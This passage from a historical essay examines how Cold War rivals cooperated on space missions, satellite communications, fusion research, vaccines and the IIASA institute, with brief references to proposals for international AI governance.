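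Both accounts cover Washington in much more detail than Moscow, which is a weakness. Public alarm after Sputnik was also milder than politicians believed. Barnhart cites an October 1957 poll in which only half of Americans were surprised that the Soviets had launched first, and 61% expected satellites to serve good purposes. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem, because leaders can race for prestige based on what they believe the public thinks.

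### When a prestige race should end

Musgrave and Nexon expect the spending to stop once the leader no longer fears for its position, either because it has won or because people have stopped judging leadership by that field. They think both happened in the case of Apollo. The United States reached the Moon, and easing tensions with Moscow made such victories less valuable.

Barnhart does not say when a prestige race ends, but the account of how one begins implies that it should end once people are sure who is ahead or lose interest in the field. A leader who feels secure again has little reason to keep paying for the race. The loser may still want to try another spectacle, so the audience's loss of interest probably matters more than the winner's satisfaction.

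The American budget only partly fits these predictions. NASA's funding began to fall in 1967, two years before the Moon landing, so victory cannot explain the first cuts. By then the agency had paid for much of Apollo's development, and the Vietnam War and social programmes were competing for money. Victory is a better explanation for why no project of similar size replaced Apollo after the last landing in 1972.

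Neither theory predicts that the rivals will cooperate afterwards. The Chinese voyages stopped in 1433 and no joint voyages followed. The end of a prestige race removes one reason for refusing to share credit, but the two sides still need a reason to work together.

### Offers during the race

The American astronaut John Glenn orbited the Earth in February 1962, and Khrushchev suggested in his message of congratulation that the two countries pool their efforts. Kennedy sent a list of proposals in March, and Khrushchev replied within two weeks. He liked several of them, including work on weather satellites and space medicine, but he made joint exploration depend on progress in disarmament.

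Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy head, and the Soviet academician Anatoli Blagonravov then reached an agreement on 8 June 1962. It covered weather satellites, measurements of the Earth's magnetic field, and communications experiments with Echo, an American balloon satellite. The two countries would mostly use their own equipment and exchange the results, so neither had to show the other its rockets. The agreement survived the Cuban missile crisis that October, but it produced results slowly. Soviet weather satellite pictures did not start reaching Washington until 1966. In 1965 the two sides agreed to write a joint work on space biology and medicine, which came out ten years later.

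Kennedy went much further on 20 September 1963, when he proposed at the United Nations that the two countries explore going to the Moon together. Only ten months earlier, he had told Webb that beating the Soviets was the whole point. Cross thinks Kennedy sincerely wanted better relations. He may also have seen that he could gain from either answer, since he would be less likely to lose the race if the Soviets accepted, and they would look like the obstacle to cooperation if they refused.

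The terms would have been hard to settle. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, suggested that the Soviet Union provide uncrewed flights and supplies while the United States carried out the landing, so Moscow would have been helping its rival win the race to the Moon. Cross writes that Khrushchev accepted the idea in principle and that the two space agencies signed an agreement, but a State Department memo quoted in the same chapter describes only a vague, noncommittal reply from him. The House of Representatives voted to forbid spending on a joint landing, and Kennedy was assassinated in November. In August 1964 the Soviet government approved its own programme to land a cosmonaut on the Moon.

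The 27 approaches that NASA's Thomas Paine counted in 1970 need some interpretation, because Paine had an interest in making the Soviets look unhelpful. Cross also rejects the view that all the initiative was American. Soviet officials accepted exchanges of data but turned down proposals that would have put their hardware beside American hardware, at a time when much of the world still believed Soviet hardware was better.

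### Why Moscow changed its mind

The German sociologist Georg Simmel, writing in the early twentieth century, distinguished competition, in which rivals seek the favour of a third party, from an ordinary fight. Two shops, for example, compete for customers, who decide which shop gains. In the 2010s another sociologist, Tobias Werron, extended the idea to contests that most people follow through the news. In these contests the third party is an imagined global audience that can award prestige, legitimacy or attention, and competitors act on what they believe it thinks. If the audience starts to reward something else, competitors may change their behaviour without liking each other any better.

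Soviet officials worried about this audience. In May 1966 Leonid Smirnov, head of the commission overseeing military industry, proposed cancelling the crewed flight Voskhod 3. He argued that a mission without a docking or manoeuvres in orbit would show the world that the Soviet Union had fallen behind. In May 1969 the ministry responsible for rockets discussed how to save face if the Americans reached the Moon.

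While the public thought the Soviet Union was ahead in space, a joint mission between equals would have benefited the United States, because Moscow would have been acknowledging the Americans as its peers. The Soviets had launched the first satellite and the first person into space, but the Moon landing gave the Americans a first at least as impressive. After the landing, the public saw the two countries as equals, although specialists could see that the Americans were well ahead in areas such as docking. An equal partnership then benefited the Soviet Union, which could present itself as the equal of the country that had reached the Moon. A NASA official drew this conclusion in 1973, when the Soviet side insisted on making a film about the joint project.

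The audience also seemed to want cooperation more than before. The *New York Times* used the phrases "space cooperation" or "cooperation in space" in 7 items in 1968 and 19 in 1969, although these numbers are too small to prove much. The files of the Soviet Academy of Sciences are better evidence. In early 1970 its staff translated two foreign articles on the subject, including one that reported Paine's complaint about 27 approaches. On 13 May, about two months after that article appeared, the Central Committee decided to open talks with NASA. In 1960, by contrast, the Academy had warned that staying out of a new international academy of astronautics would look uncooperative, but the leadership stayed out anyway.

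Space agencies also had to compete with other programmes for their governments' money. The CIA estimated in 1969 that Soviet space spending had been growing more slowly since 1965. Leonid Brezhnev was less enthusiastic about space than Khrushchev had been, and Sergei Korolev, the programme's chief designer, had died in 1966. Articles in the newspaper *Izvestia* defended the cost of spaceflight against people who doubted its value. A joint mission could revive public interest in both countries. Each agency also had a stake in the other's survival, since deep cuts in one country would have made spending in the other harder to justify.

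Western Europe, Japan and India were also building up their space programmes, and President Nixon was inviting American allies to take part in what came after Apollo. Simmel observed that when a third member joins a pair, any two can combine and leave the other out. The Soviet Union had set up its own council for international space work in 1966, but secrecy and bureaucracy hampered it. A Soviet review written in 1975 listed the country's greater prestige among the joint flight's main benefits and described leading nations as indispensable to large international projects.

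The Americans wanted contact for a different reason. Moscow kept its plans secret, so NASA could not rule out another surprise. During the preparations, the American project director repeatedly asked for more information, including on the accident that had killed three cosmonauts aboard Soyuz 11 in 1971. After visiting the United States in 1972, Mstislav Keldysh, the Academy's president, told colleagues that the Americans feared new Soviet surprises.

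All these pressures favored cooperation in 1970, but the records do not show how much weight the Central Committee gave to each. They show what officials read and recommended. No Soviet leader is recorded as saying that the Moon landing had made a joint flight acceptable, so the idea of public parity is a plausible inference from the incentives. The race was also not completely over for Soviet engineers. They launched their giant Moon rocket for the fourth time in November 1972, six months after the two governments had agreed to the joint flight, and it failed again.

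### Détente or the engineers

Scholars have usually explained the joint flight in one of two simpler ways. Olga Krasnyak (2018) and Eligar Sadeh, James Lester and Willy Sadeh (1996) treat it mainly as a political symbol that détente made possible. Yuri Karash argued in a 1999 book that space officials drove it, because both programmes were in difficulty and cooperation served the officials' professional interests.

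The early dates support Karash. Keldysh had already answered Paine encouragingly, and in April 1970 he and the minister in charge of rockets recommended negotiations, two years before the first treaties limiting the two countries' nuclear forces. But the officials needed the party's permission, and they got a firm commitment to fly in 1975 only at the Moscow summit of May 1972. Professional interest explains who proposed the work, but détente is a much better explanation of why the leaders approved it and made it a public event. The Space Review's *International cooperation and competition in space (part 1)* also describes the flight as a symbol of détente, not a main cause of it.

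The engineers had to build this equality into the hardware. In earlier docking systems, one spacecraft pushed a probe into a socket on the other, so one was active and the other passive. For the joint flight, the engineers designed a mechanism with matching halves, either of which could take the active role. The cabin atmospheres were also incompatible. Apollo's crew breathed nearly pure oxygen at about a third of normal atmospheric pressure, and Soyuz held ordinary air at normal pressure. NASA built an airlock to connect the two craft, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz while they were joined. The astronauts spoke Russian during the flight and the cosmonauts spoke English.

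### INTELSAT and the value of a lead

The United States was already leading a large international space project before the Moon race was decided. In August 1964 it and a group of allies signed the agreement that created INTELSAT, an organisation to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. An American position paper from that February, which the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* reproduces, estimated that Europe was at least several years from launching such satellites on its own rockets, and noted that American bargaining power might be at its peak.

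The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave members ownership of the satellites and votes in proportion to what they paid. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, managed the system. The negotiators based the first shares on estimates of international telephone traffic, which gave the United States about 61%.

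For the most important decisions, the American side needed the support of members holding another 12.5%. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Western Europe could delay such a decision but not block it. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% in total, and the existing members' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below 0.83 × 61%, or about 50.6%.

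Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which recommends Intelsat as a precedent for AI, explains why the Europeans conceded control of the organisation to the United States. They considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology, and they got a promise to renegotiate in return. Europe's position had improved by the time permanent rules took effect in 1973. The new rules capped the American vote at 40%, ended Comsat's control of management after a transition, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

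The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat. American officials had suggested talks in February 1963, and Moscow agreed a year later. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, then recommended waiting until June, when negotiations with the allies would be advanced enough that the risks of Soviet participation "would be minimal". When the two sides met in Geneva, Blagonravov's delegation asked why the plan gave so much weight to telephone calls and so little to television. According to the CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), the Soviet Union would have had 0.5% of the votes by the American measure.

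Moscow announced a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1967, and its members signed the founding agreement in November 1971.

| | INTELSAT | Intersputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | By share of investment under the 1964 rules | One country, one vote |
| Who controlled the technology | Mainly the United States | The Soviet Union |
| Members in May 1972 | 83 | 9, all communist |
| Satellites in May 1972 | 7 in working order | A prototype in testing |

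Intersputnik was less equal in practice than under its voting rule, because the other members depended on Soviet satellites and rockets. By 1972 the CIA thought Moscow wanted a limited working relationship with INTELSAT. The American and Soviet governments had already agreed to run the emergency "hot line" between their capitals through both countries' satellites.

The American lead allowed a quick agreement with countries that wanted the service and could not provide it themselves. It did not have the same effect on the Soviet Union, most of whose long-distance calls were domestic. This fits well with Fearon's model, in which what matters is how badly a state needs a deal. The United States did not need the Soviet Union either, and its diplomats preferred to settle the terms before Moscow could influence them.

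### From the handshake to the space station

After 1975 the two agencies discussed docking the American space shuttle with a Soviet Salyut station, and in 1977 they agreed to study it. The plan ended as relations worsened. In 1982 the Reagan administration let the general agreement on space cooperation expire to protest martial law in Poland.

Less conspicuous work continued. American researchers flew experiments on Soviet satellites carrying animals, including one launched in 1983, when relations were very bad. The two countries also joined Canada and France in a satellite system for locating ships and aircraft in distress. The Soviet Union launched the system's first satellite in June 1982, weeks after the general agreement had expired, and by September it had helped rescuers find the survivors of a plane crash in Canada. Joint human flights were politically valuable because they drew wide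 attention, which also made them an obvious thing to give up in protest.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a new space agreement in 1987, but large joint missions resumed only after the Soviet collapse. Between 1995 and 1998, American shuttles docked nine times with the Russian station Mir, and seven American astronauts lived there. NASA paid Russia about $400 million. The American government also wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers employed at home, which The Space Review identifies as a major reason for bringing Russia into the International Space Station. In 1993, during negotiations over its entry, Russia agreed to follow international limits on missile exports and to scale back a sale of rocket technology to India.

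This is the clearest case in spaceflight of cooperation following rivalry. Russia had lost its superpower standing and needed the money, and the United States was rich enough to set many of the terms. But Russia had more experience than anyone at keeping people in orbit for months, so it had expertise to offer in return.

The partners launched the first piece of the International Space Station in 1998, and crews have lived there since November 2000. The design made the United States and Russia depend on each other. The American side supplies most of the electricity, and Russian engines have provided most of the thrust that keeps the station at the right height. NASA suspended much of its other contact with Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 but kept working with it on the station. At the time, NASA relied entirely on Russian Soyuz craft to carry its astronauts.

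Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test for the International Space Station partnership. Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency, threatened to end cooperation on the station, but in March a Soyuz brought an American astronaut home on schedule with two cosmonauts. In July NASA and the Russian agency agreed to carry each other's crew members, so that at least one American and one Russian would be aboard if either country's spacecraft were grounded. Russia's new space chief said that month that Russia would leave the station after 2024, but in 2023 the government confirmed that it would stay until 2028. The European Space Agency ended its partnership with Russia on a Mars rover that was almost ready for launch.

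Europe's joint rover project with Russia and the International Space Station had both grown out of better relations, so goodwill can't explain why only the station partnership survived. Europe could replace the Russian parts of its rover if it accepted a delay of several years, but the station's partners could not easily separate while people were living on board. Both sides stood to lose a great deal if the station agreement ended, which in Fearon's account helps an agreement to hold. NASA has since reduced its dependence on Russia by using American cargo craft to raise the station's orbit.

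### The law against working with China

China sent its first astronaut into orbit in 2003. In April 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies unless a law specifically allowed it. Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman behind the measure, objected to China's human rights record and feared that the country would acquire American technology. Congress has renewed the restriction in later spending laws, which allow exceptions if NASA certifies that the work carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and involves no officials responsible for human rights abuses.

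In 2011 the United States was far ahead of China in space, and Congress used that position to keep a competitor out, much as the Allied academies had used theirs after 1919. This suggests that a clear lead is not enough to bring rivals together. China was already planning its own space station rather than waiting for an invitation to the International Space Station, and it finished assembling that station in 2022.

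The restriction has not stopped all contact. In 2021 the two space agencies exchanged data on the orbits of their spacecraft around Mars to avoid a collision. NASA later obtained an exception so that American researchers could apply to study Moon samples that a Chinese probe had brought back, and in 2025 China included two American universities among the recipients. The countries still deal with each other over safety and research materials, as the Americans and Soviets did in the early 1980s, but they have no joint missions.

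These cases suggest that whether cooperation can begin during a rivalry depends on the kind of work. Rivals exchanged data while they were racing, including in some of the worst years of the Cold War. Joint human missions began only after the contest for the most famous firsts had faded, and only when leaders wanted better relations. American and Russian crews flew together under those conditions in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, but American leaders have refused joint missions with China. Once the space station existed, mutual dependence kept the partners together through a new period of hostility, but the record contains no example of rivals starting such a project during a hostile period.

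The United States and China now lead separate groups with plans for the Moon. Dozens of countries have signed the American-led Artemis Accords, a set of principles for lunar exploration, and Russia agreed in 2021 to plan a lunar research station with China. Barnhart sees signs of a second prestige race. As with INTELSAT and Intersputnik, the rivalry has encouraged each side to seek partners among other countries.

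## Fusion, vaccines and systems analysis during the Cold War

American and Soviet crews flew together only when their governments were on fairly good terms. But scientists from the two blocs worked together on fusion energy and polio in some years when relations were much worse, and neither side had to win a contest first. They also set up a joint research institute, but only after six years of argument over who could join and who would run it.

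### Opening a secret field

In nuclear fusion, light nuclei combine and release energy, as they do in the Sun. Most reactor designs use two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, at about 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and it would cool immediately if it touched a wall. The tokamak, which Soviet physicists invented in the 1950s, uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma inside a ring-shaped chamber. Coils produce a field that runs around the ring, and an electric current through the plasma twists that field, which keeps the particles from drifting into the walls.

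The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all began fusion research in secret, partly because it might help them make bombs. *History of Fusion* (Chuyanov, 2009), a talk by a physicist who worked in the Soviet programme, explains that neutrons from fusion can turn uranium into plutonium. An ordinary reactor releases about 200 million electronvolts of energy for each neutron it can spare for this, compared with about 17.5 million in a fusion reactor. Because the cost of a plant depends largely on its power, plutonium made by fusion was expected to cost about a tenth as much. By 1956, however, the Soviet Union had found other ways to make enough plutonium.

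In April of that year Nikita Khrushchev visited Britain with Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme. Kurchatov lectured to about 300 physicists at Harwell, Britain's main nuclear laboratory, and showed them equations, diagrams and high-speed photographs of Soviet experiments. According to ITER's *60 years ago*, the physicists learned that their Soviet counterparts had been trying much the same things and were stuck on similar problems. Kurchatov did not propose joint work, but the lecture put pressure on Western governments to release something in return.

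Some American officials suspected a trick. Later in 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission voted to approach Britain about joint rules for declassifying fusion research, with only its chairman, Lewis Strauss, voting against. The United States had earlier published the principle of gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium. Willard Libby, another commissioner, believed that this had improved the American process, but Strauss replied that the Russians had probably used the information to develop their own. Strauss was making the relative-gains argument almost exactly as Grieco later stated it.

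In September 1958, all three countries released their fusion research at the second Geneva conference on atomic energy, which some 5,000 people attended (ITER, *Two weeks in September, 1958*). The countries were still competing for attention, and Time magazine reported that the Americans had published a 216-page history of their programme for the occasion.

### Taking a thermometer to Moscow

A fusion reactor has to produce much more energy than its plasma loses. Chuyanov gives a rough formula for how close a machine comes. Let n be the density of the plasma, T its temperature and τ the time for which it holds its heat. At the temperatures a reactor needs, fusion power rises roughly as n²T², while the plasma loses heat at a rate of 3nT/τ. Dividing the first by the second gives

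gain ∝ nTτ

so a machine improves if its plasma is denser, hotter or better insulated.

At a conference in Novosibirsk in August 1968, Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, announced that the T-3 tokamak in Moscow had reached 10 million degrees and held its heat for more than 10 milliseconds. The best American machine of a different type, at Princeton, had never exceeded 1 million degrees or held its heat for more than 1 millisecond. At equal density, the Soviet figures implied at least a hundredfold improvement. Many Western physicists did not believe the figures because the Soviet team had measured the temperature only indirectly.

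Artsimovich invited British physicists to check. They had spent five years developing a method called Thomson scattering, which involves firing a laser into a plasma and collecting the light that bounces off its electrons. An electron moving towards or away from the detector slightly changes the light's colour, so a hotter plasma scatters a wider spread of colours. The plasma in T-3 was only about a millionth as dense as air, so the signal was very faint.

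A team from Culham, the British fusion laboratory, arrived in Moscow in the spring of 1969 with 5 tonnes of equipment. According to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, they cut windows into the machine, mounted the laser so that vibrations would not disturb it, and had fired it into 88 bursts of plasma by early August. Most readings were around 10 million degrees. The team's paper in *Nature*, *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), reports temperatures from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, or about 1 million to 12 million degrees, which agreed with other methods where the team could compare them. Chuyanov, looking back forty years later, remembers the result as almost twice as good as the Soviet claim, but the paper is more reliable evidence.

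Princeton quickly converted its machine into a tokamak, and laboratories in Europe and Japan built their own. Soviet tanks had entered Prague two weeks after the Novosibirsk conference, yet the British had assembled their team by December. Chuyanov went to Culham in exchange for the British team's visit.

The Soviet Union was ahead in fusion research. *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion* (Curli, 2022) quotes a 1966 American government report that put the Soviet effort at twice the American one. Soviet leaders avoided joint space missions while they seemed to be ahead, but in fusion they had a reason to let foreigners in, because no one abroad would credit the achievement until someone else had measured it. Showing foreigners the T-3 also revealed far less of military value than showing them a rocket would have.

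### From INTOR to ITER

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to cooperate on fusion in 1973. Five years later the International Atomic Energy Agency set up INTOR, a study of a large experimental tokamak by scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, Europe and Japan. They first met on 23 November 1978, according to ITER's *INTOR*. The scientists met in Vienna two to four times a year and worked on assigned problems at home in between. The work continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In *Geneva summit fuels hopes for tapping fire of the stars* (1985), Weston Stacey, the leader of the American team, told the Christian Science Monitor that Soviet colleagues had supplied important ideas the Americans could not have got elsewhere. But no government had committed to building anything.

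Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. Evgeny Velikhov, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, suggested a joint reactor to him before a visit to Paris that autumn. In *Evgeny Velikhov*, an interview with Petrov (2015), he recalled that an American friend at the Department of Energy was sure nothing would come of it, and that Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, and his assistant Richard Perle opposed the idea. President Mitterrand of France liked it, and on 21 November Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan endorsed international work on fusion at the end of their summit in Geneva. They signed their first arms treaty two years later, so the commitment to fusion did not depend on an agreement about weapons, though it did depend on both leaders wanting a better relationship and needing something to announce.

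The project remained difficult after the Cold War ended. The partners had begun designing the reactor, ITER, in 1988. Ten years later, Congress stopped paying for the American share and the United States left. Europe, Japan and Russia continued with a smaller, cheaper design. The United States returned in 2003, and China and South Korea joined the same year.

A dispute over the site then delayed the project by about eighteen months. The European Union, Russia and China wanted it at Cadarache in southern France, while the United States and South Korea backed a Japanese site. Japan gave way in June 2005 in return for European money for research facilities in Japan, as well as a fifth of the project's staff posts, though it would pay only about a tenth of the cost. The standoff resembles Fearon's war of attrition, but the European Union and Japan were on friendly terms.

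Seven parties, including India, signed the ITER agreement on 21 November 2006, exactly twenty-one years after the Geneva statement. Each supplies most of its share as finished parts, and all receive the results. The reactor is still under construction. In 2024, its managers presented a schedule with the first research operations in 2034 and the first use of deuterium and tritium in 2039. Russia has stayed in the project since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and a large magnet it supplied reached the site in February 2023. The United States and China, which have no joint space missions, are both still members.

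### Why governments opened the field

ITER's account of the Harwell lecture treats strategic balance with the United States as the precondition for Soviet openness, but the argument is weak. The account dates the first Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1952, a year too early, and in 1956 the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. The Soviet leaders may have felt secure enough to talk even without parity in arms.

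A simpler explanation is that countries were willing to share fusion research because it had turned out to have little prospect of an early economic return. Felice Ippolito, an Italian official at Geneva in 1958, reported that the leading scientists there thought industrial uses were very far away. He thought this was probably why the Soviet delegates were so open about fusion and so guarded about every other nuclear subject. Frank von Hippel, an American physicist who worked with Velikhov in the 1980s, gives much the same explanation in Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*.

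The president of the first Geneva conference predicted in 1955 that scientists would control fusion within twenty years. In January 1958 British newspapers announced that fusion would provide limitless fuel, after physicists at Harwell misread results from a machine called ZETA. Governments were releasing fusion research while much of the public thought success was close.

Whether governments shared fusion research depended more on its military value than on its commercial value. Laser fusion researchers use lasers to crush small pellets of fuel, and in the 1960s and 1970s their method was at least as far from producing electricity as the tokamak was. Scienceline (2015) describes how the historian Alex Wellerstein pieced together the secret history of laser fusion from declassified files. The American government kept much of this work classified until 1993 because crushing a pellet involves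 some of the same physics as a hydrogen bomb. Both methods were far from commercial use, but governments shared only tokamak research, which was not close to weapons design.

Even when research had little military value, governments did not welcome every kind of joint work. Curli describes a 1958 plan for CERN and Euratom, the nuclear agency of six Western European countries, to coordinate fusion research. Britain resisted the plan because it was well ahead of its neighbours and had a privileged arrangement with the Americans. It was willing to publish but not to merge its programme with weaker ones.

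### Sabin's vaccine and Soviet children

The first polio vaccine, which Jonas Salk developed and the United States licensed in 1955, contained killed virus and had to be injected. Albert Sabin, another American, developed an oral vaccine from live, weakened virus. It was cheaper and easier to give, but the virus could spread from vaccinated children to others and might regain its strength as it spread. Only a very large trial could show whether the vaccine was safe, and the United States was a poor place to hold one because so many children had already received Salk's vaccine.

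The Soviet Union had growing polio epidemics and millions of unvaccinated children. Gulf News reports that the State Department and its Soviet counterpart helped virologists from the two countries make contact in 1956. Sabin sent his virus strains to Mikhail Chumakov in Moscow and Anatoli Smorodintsev in Leningrad, and he did not patent the vaccine. Bunk, a history website, says the 1958 exchange agreement gave such work a structure, but these contacts began two years earlier.

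Some Soviet virologists preferred Salk's vaccine, reasoning that the Americans had at least tested it on their own children. TheArticle's *The vaccine and the Iron Curtain* repeats a story that officials refused to allow a mass trial until Chumakov appealed to Anastas Mikoyan, a Soviet leader he knew personally.

Chumakov and Smorodintsev ran the main trials in 1959. The usual figure is about 10 million children, though TheArticle gives 16.5 million. The government then ordered vaccination for everyone under 20, about 77 million people. An online exhibit at Santa Clara University gives a figure of nearly 100 million, which probably combines the trials with the campaign that followed. Most of the children were not in a placebo-controlled trial, so Western scientists wanted an outside opinion. The World Health Organization (WHO) sent Dorothy Horstmann, a virologist at Yale, who reported favourably.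 American regulators had licensed all three strains of the vaccine by 1962.

The trials took place during the Berlin crisis that began in November 1958, so they are good evidence that substantial joint research can proceed during a tense period. The two sides also did not have to agree on how to share the credit. An article by V. A. Smirnova describes how Soviet officials and newspapers used the success to raise the country's prestige and sometimes presented the Soviet organisers as the inventors. Americans could celebrate Sabin. The two countries would have found it much harder to give different accounts of a joint spaceflight with both crews on television.

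### Smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox, which was killing about 2 million people a year. The Soviet Union had just resumed active membership of the organisation after a nine-year absence. The member states agreed to the proposal in 1959 but provided little money. The United States was putting most of its support into a campaign against malaria.

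American policy changed in 1965, when President Johnson backed a smallpox programme in West and Central Africa. The WHO began a much larger effort in January 1967 under D. A. Henderson, an American epidemiologist. Between 1958 and 1979, the Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which kept well in hot countries. The United States supplied money, epidemiologists and equipment, including jet injectors, and an American company let the WHO use its two-pronged needle without royalties. Health workers increasingly searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case instead of trying to reach everybody.

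The last natural smallpox infection occurred in Somalia in October 1977. An international commission certified the eradication of the disease on 9 December 1979, about two weeks before Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the WHO's member states endorsed the finding in May 1980.

Ken Alibek, a senior official in the secret Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had stockpiled the smallpox virus as a weapon and expanded the work after the disease was eradicated. As other countries stopped vaccinating, their populations became easier to infect. The Soviet Union could therefore help to eliminate smallpox while preparing to use it as a weapon.

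### An institute with two Germanies

Systems analysis is the use of mathematical models to study large undertakings such as power networks, hospitals and city traffic. In 1966 the Johnson administration considered founding an East–West institute for it, as part of a policy of building bridges to the Soviet bloc. McDonald (1998), in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, follows the negotiations that led to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). The first American negotiator was McGeorge Bundy, president of the Ford Foundation and a former White House adviser. His Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a science official and son-in-law of Premier Aleksei Kosygin.

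The hardest problem was East Germany, which the United States and West Germany did not recognise as a state. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, opposed announcing the institute in 1966 for that reason. The Soviet government wanted to raise East Germany's standing. In June 1968 British organisers held a planning meeting in Sussex, but Soviet, Polish and East German scientists cancelled at the last moment. They cited tension over Berlin, but Gvishiani later explained that the presence of a West German team had made East German participation an issue. The invasion of Czechoslovakia two months later had no visible effect on the talks.

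The negotiators solved the problem by making the institute formally nongovernmental, with academies and similar bodies as members. An American organisation could then join alongside an East German one without either government recognising the other. Like the Antarctic Treaty, the arrangement worked because it left the underlying dispute unresolved. Howard Raiffa, the first director, called East German membership "our first crisis" in a talk included in IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years*. Governments still funded the institute through its members. In the United States, the National Science Foundation passed public money to the National Academy of Sciences, which became the member.

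Leadership and control took longer:

- Bundy and Gvishiani agreed orally in July 1969 that the director would be American and the chairman of the council Soviet. The Soviet side wanted a powerful council, and the Americans wanted a free hand for the director.
- The two superpowers would each pay a third of the $3 million budget, and the other members would divide the rest equally.
- Some important decisions would need three quarters of the founding members. Rogers, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, lists eight planned founders, three of them communist. The five Western members could not reach six votes alone, so each bloc had a veto.
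- Western negotiators wanted the director to choose all the researchers. Their Eastern counterparts wanted national quotas and eventually gave up most of them.
- The Soviet side preferred Vienna and the Americans London or Paris. France offered Fontainebleau, but the cost of repairs kept rising. France would also have needed a treaty to grant tax privileges, and neither Washington nor Bonn would sign one alongside East Germany. The institute went to Laxenburg, outside Vienna.

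Twelve organisations founded IIASA in London in October 1972. Détente helped at the end, since the Moscow summit took place in May and the two Germanies recognised each other in December, but the main ideas were in place by 1969. The United States was well ahead in systems analysis, and officials in both countries thought the Soviet Union had something to learn. Formal equality was still necessary, and the Soviet side could accept an American director partly because it got the chairmanship and a veto.

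The institute's position worsened in 1982, when the Reagan administration withdrew support, citing poor research, lack of Soviet reciprocity, Soviet abuse of the institute and martial law in Poland. The National Academy had looked at the classified evidence and wanted to stay, but it gave up the membership. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over and raised 57% of the 1983 dues. The Soviet Union nearly left too, until Gvishiani's allies persuaded Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, that it should stay. The institute had been made nongovernmental to get around the German question, and that status also protected it when Washington withdrew support. Full White House backing returned only as the Cold War was ending.

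IIASA's political influence is harder to establish. According to the summary of *The Power of Systems*, a history of the institute, IIASA gave Soviet scientists a rare place to test new ideas and prepared the way for important policy breakthroughs. McDonald finds many lasting friendships and joint papers but little evidence that what people learned there regularly reached policymakers.

### What made the work easier

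| | Fusion | Vaccines | Systems analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low for tokamaks, high for laser fusion | Low for polio, higher for smallpox | Low, because the founders excluded strategic topics |
| Complementary assets | Soviet machine and British laser; later, shared costs | American strains, money and staff; Soviet trials and vaccine doses | American methods; Soviet money and political support |
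| Cost of delay | Small in any one year | Deaths and paralysis every year | Small |
| Need for equal status | Modest between laboratories, greater in ITER | Slight | Very strong |

The polio partners went from first contact to mass trials in about three years. Founding IIASA took six years, and ITER took twenty-one to get from a summit to a construction agreement. Fearon's model roughly predicts this pattern, since delay was most harmful for polio and a permanent institution gives negotiators more to bargain over than a single trial does. But Sabin gave the strains away, so there was little to bargain over, and much of ITER's delay came from design problems and budgets.

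Smallpox shows why it matters who is harmed by delay. Millions of people died while the first campaign was short of money, but most of them lived in poor countries, and neither superpower suffered much from the wait. Complementary assets seem to have mattered more consistently. In each case at least one side had something the other could not easily get, whether a working tokamak, unvaccinated children or experience with a new method.

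The need for equal status depended less on the subject than on how the work was organized. Virologists could exchange strains without deciding which country ranked higher, but an institute has a director, a budget and a list of members, and each of these can imply a ranking.

### Whether these cases were too easy

A sceptic can say that governments cooperated here because little was at stake, so these cases tell us nothing about technologies that could decide a war or transform an economy. Much of the record supports this view. IIASA's founders excluded strategic topics. *Magnetic Fusion Research* (1985), a White House fact sheet for that year's summit, projected practical fusion power in the middle or later part of the twenty-first century, noted that many countries already understood the basic science, and promised that Western limits on exporting sensitive technology would still apply.

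Even so, some officials at the time thought the work was risky. Strauss feared that the Soviet Union would profit from American openness, Weinberger and Perle opposed joint fusion research, and Pentagon officials regularly turned out in large numbers to oppose IIASA. These cases show that rivals can do serious joint research before they settle their contest. But the secrecy around laser fusion suggests that they will not share a technology while it promises a large and early advantage.

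Suspicion of spying alone helped end IIASA's American government funding, even though the institute had no secrets to steal. In 1981 a British magazine accused its Soviet secretary of espionage. He denied it but resigned at once, and people who know the classified record still disagree about how much Soviet misuse there was. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes a joint institute for AI safety modelled on IIASA. It is too optimistic in arguing that spying never became a major problem at IIASA because the institute did no secret work.

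## Nuclear test monitoring and warhead safety, 1958 to 2005

Governments kept laser fusion secret because it was close to bomb design, but they let scientists from rival countries help them work out how to detect nuclear explosions and, later, prevent warhead accidents. Because this work concerned the weapons at the centre of the rivalry, it had a better chance than fusion or vaccines of helping the two sides agree on terms, but it also gave each side more reason to suspect the other's scientists.

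### Telling a small bomb from an earthquake

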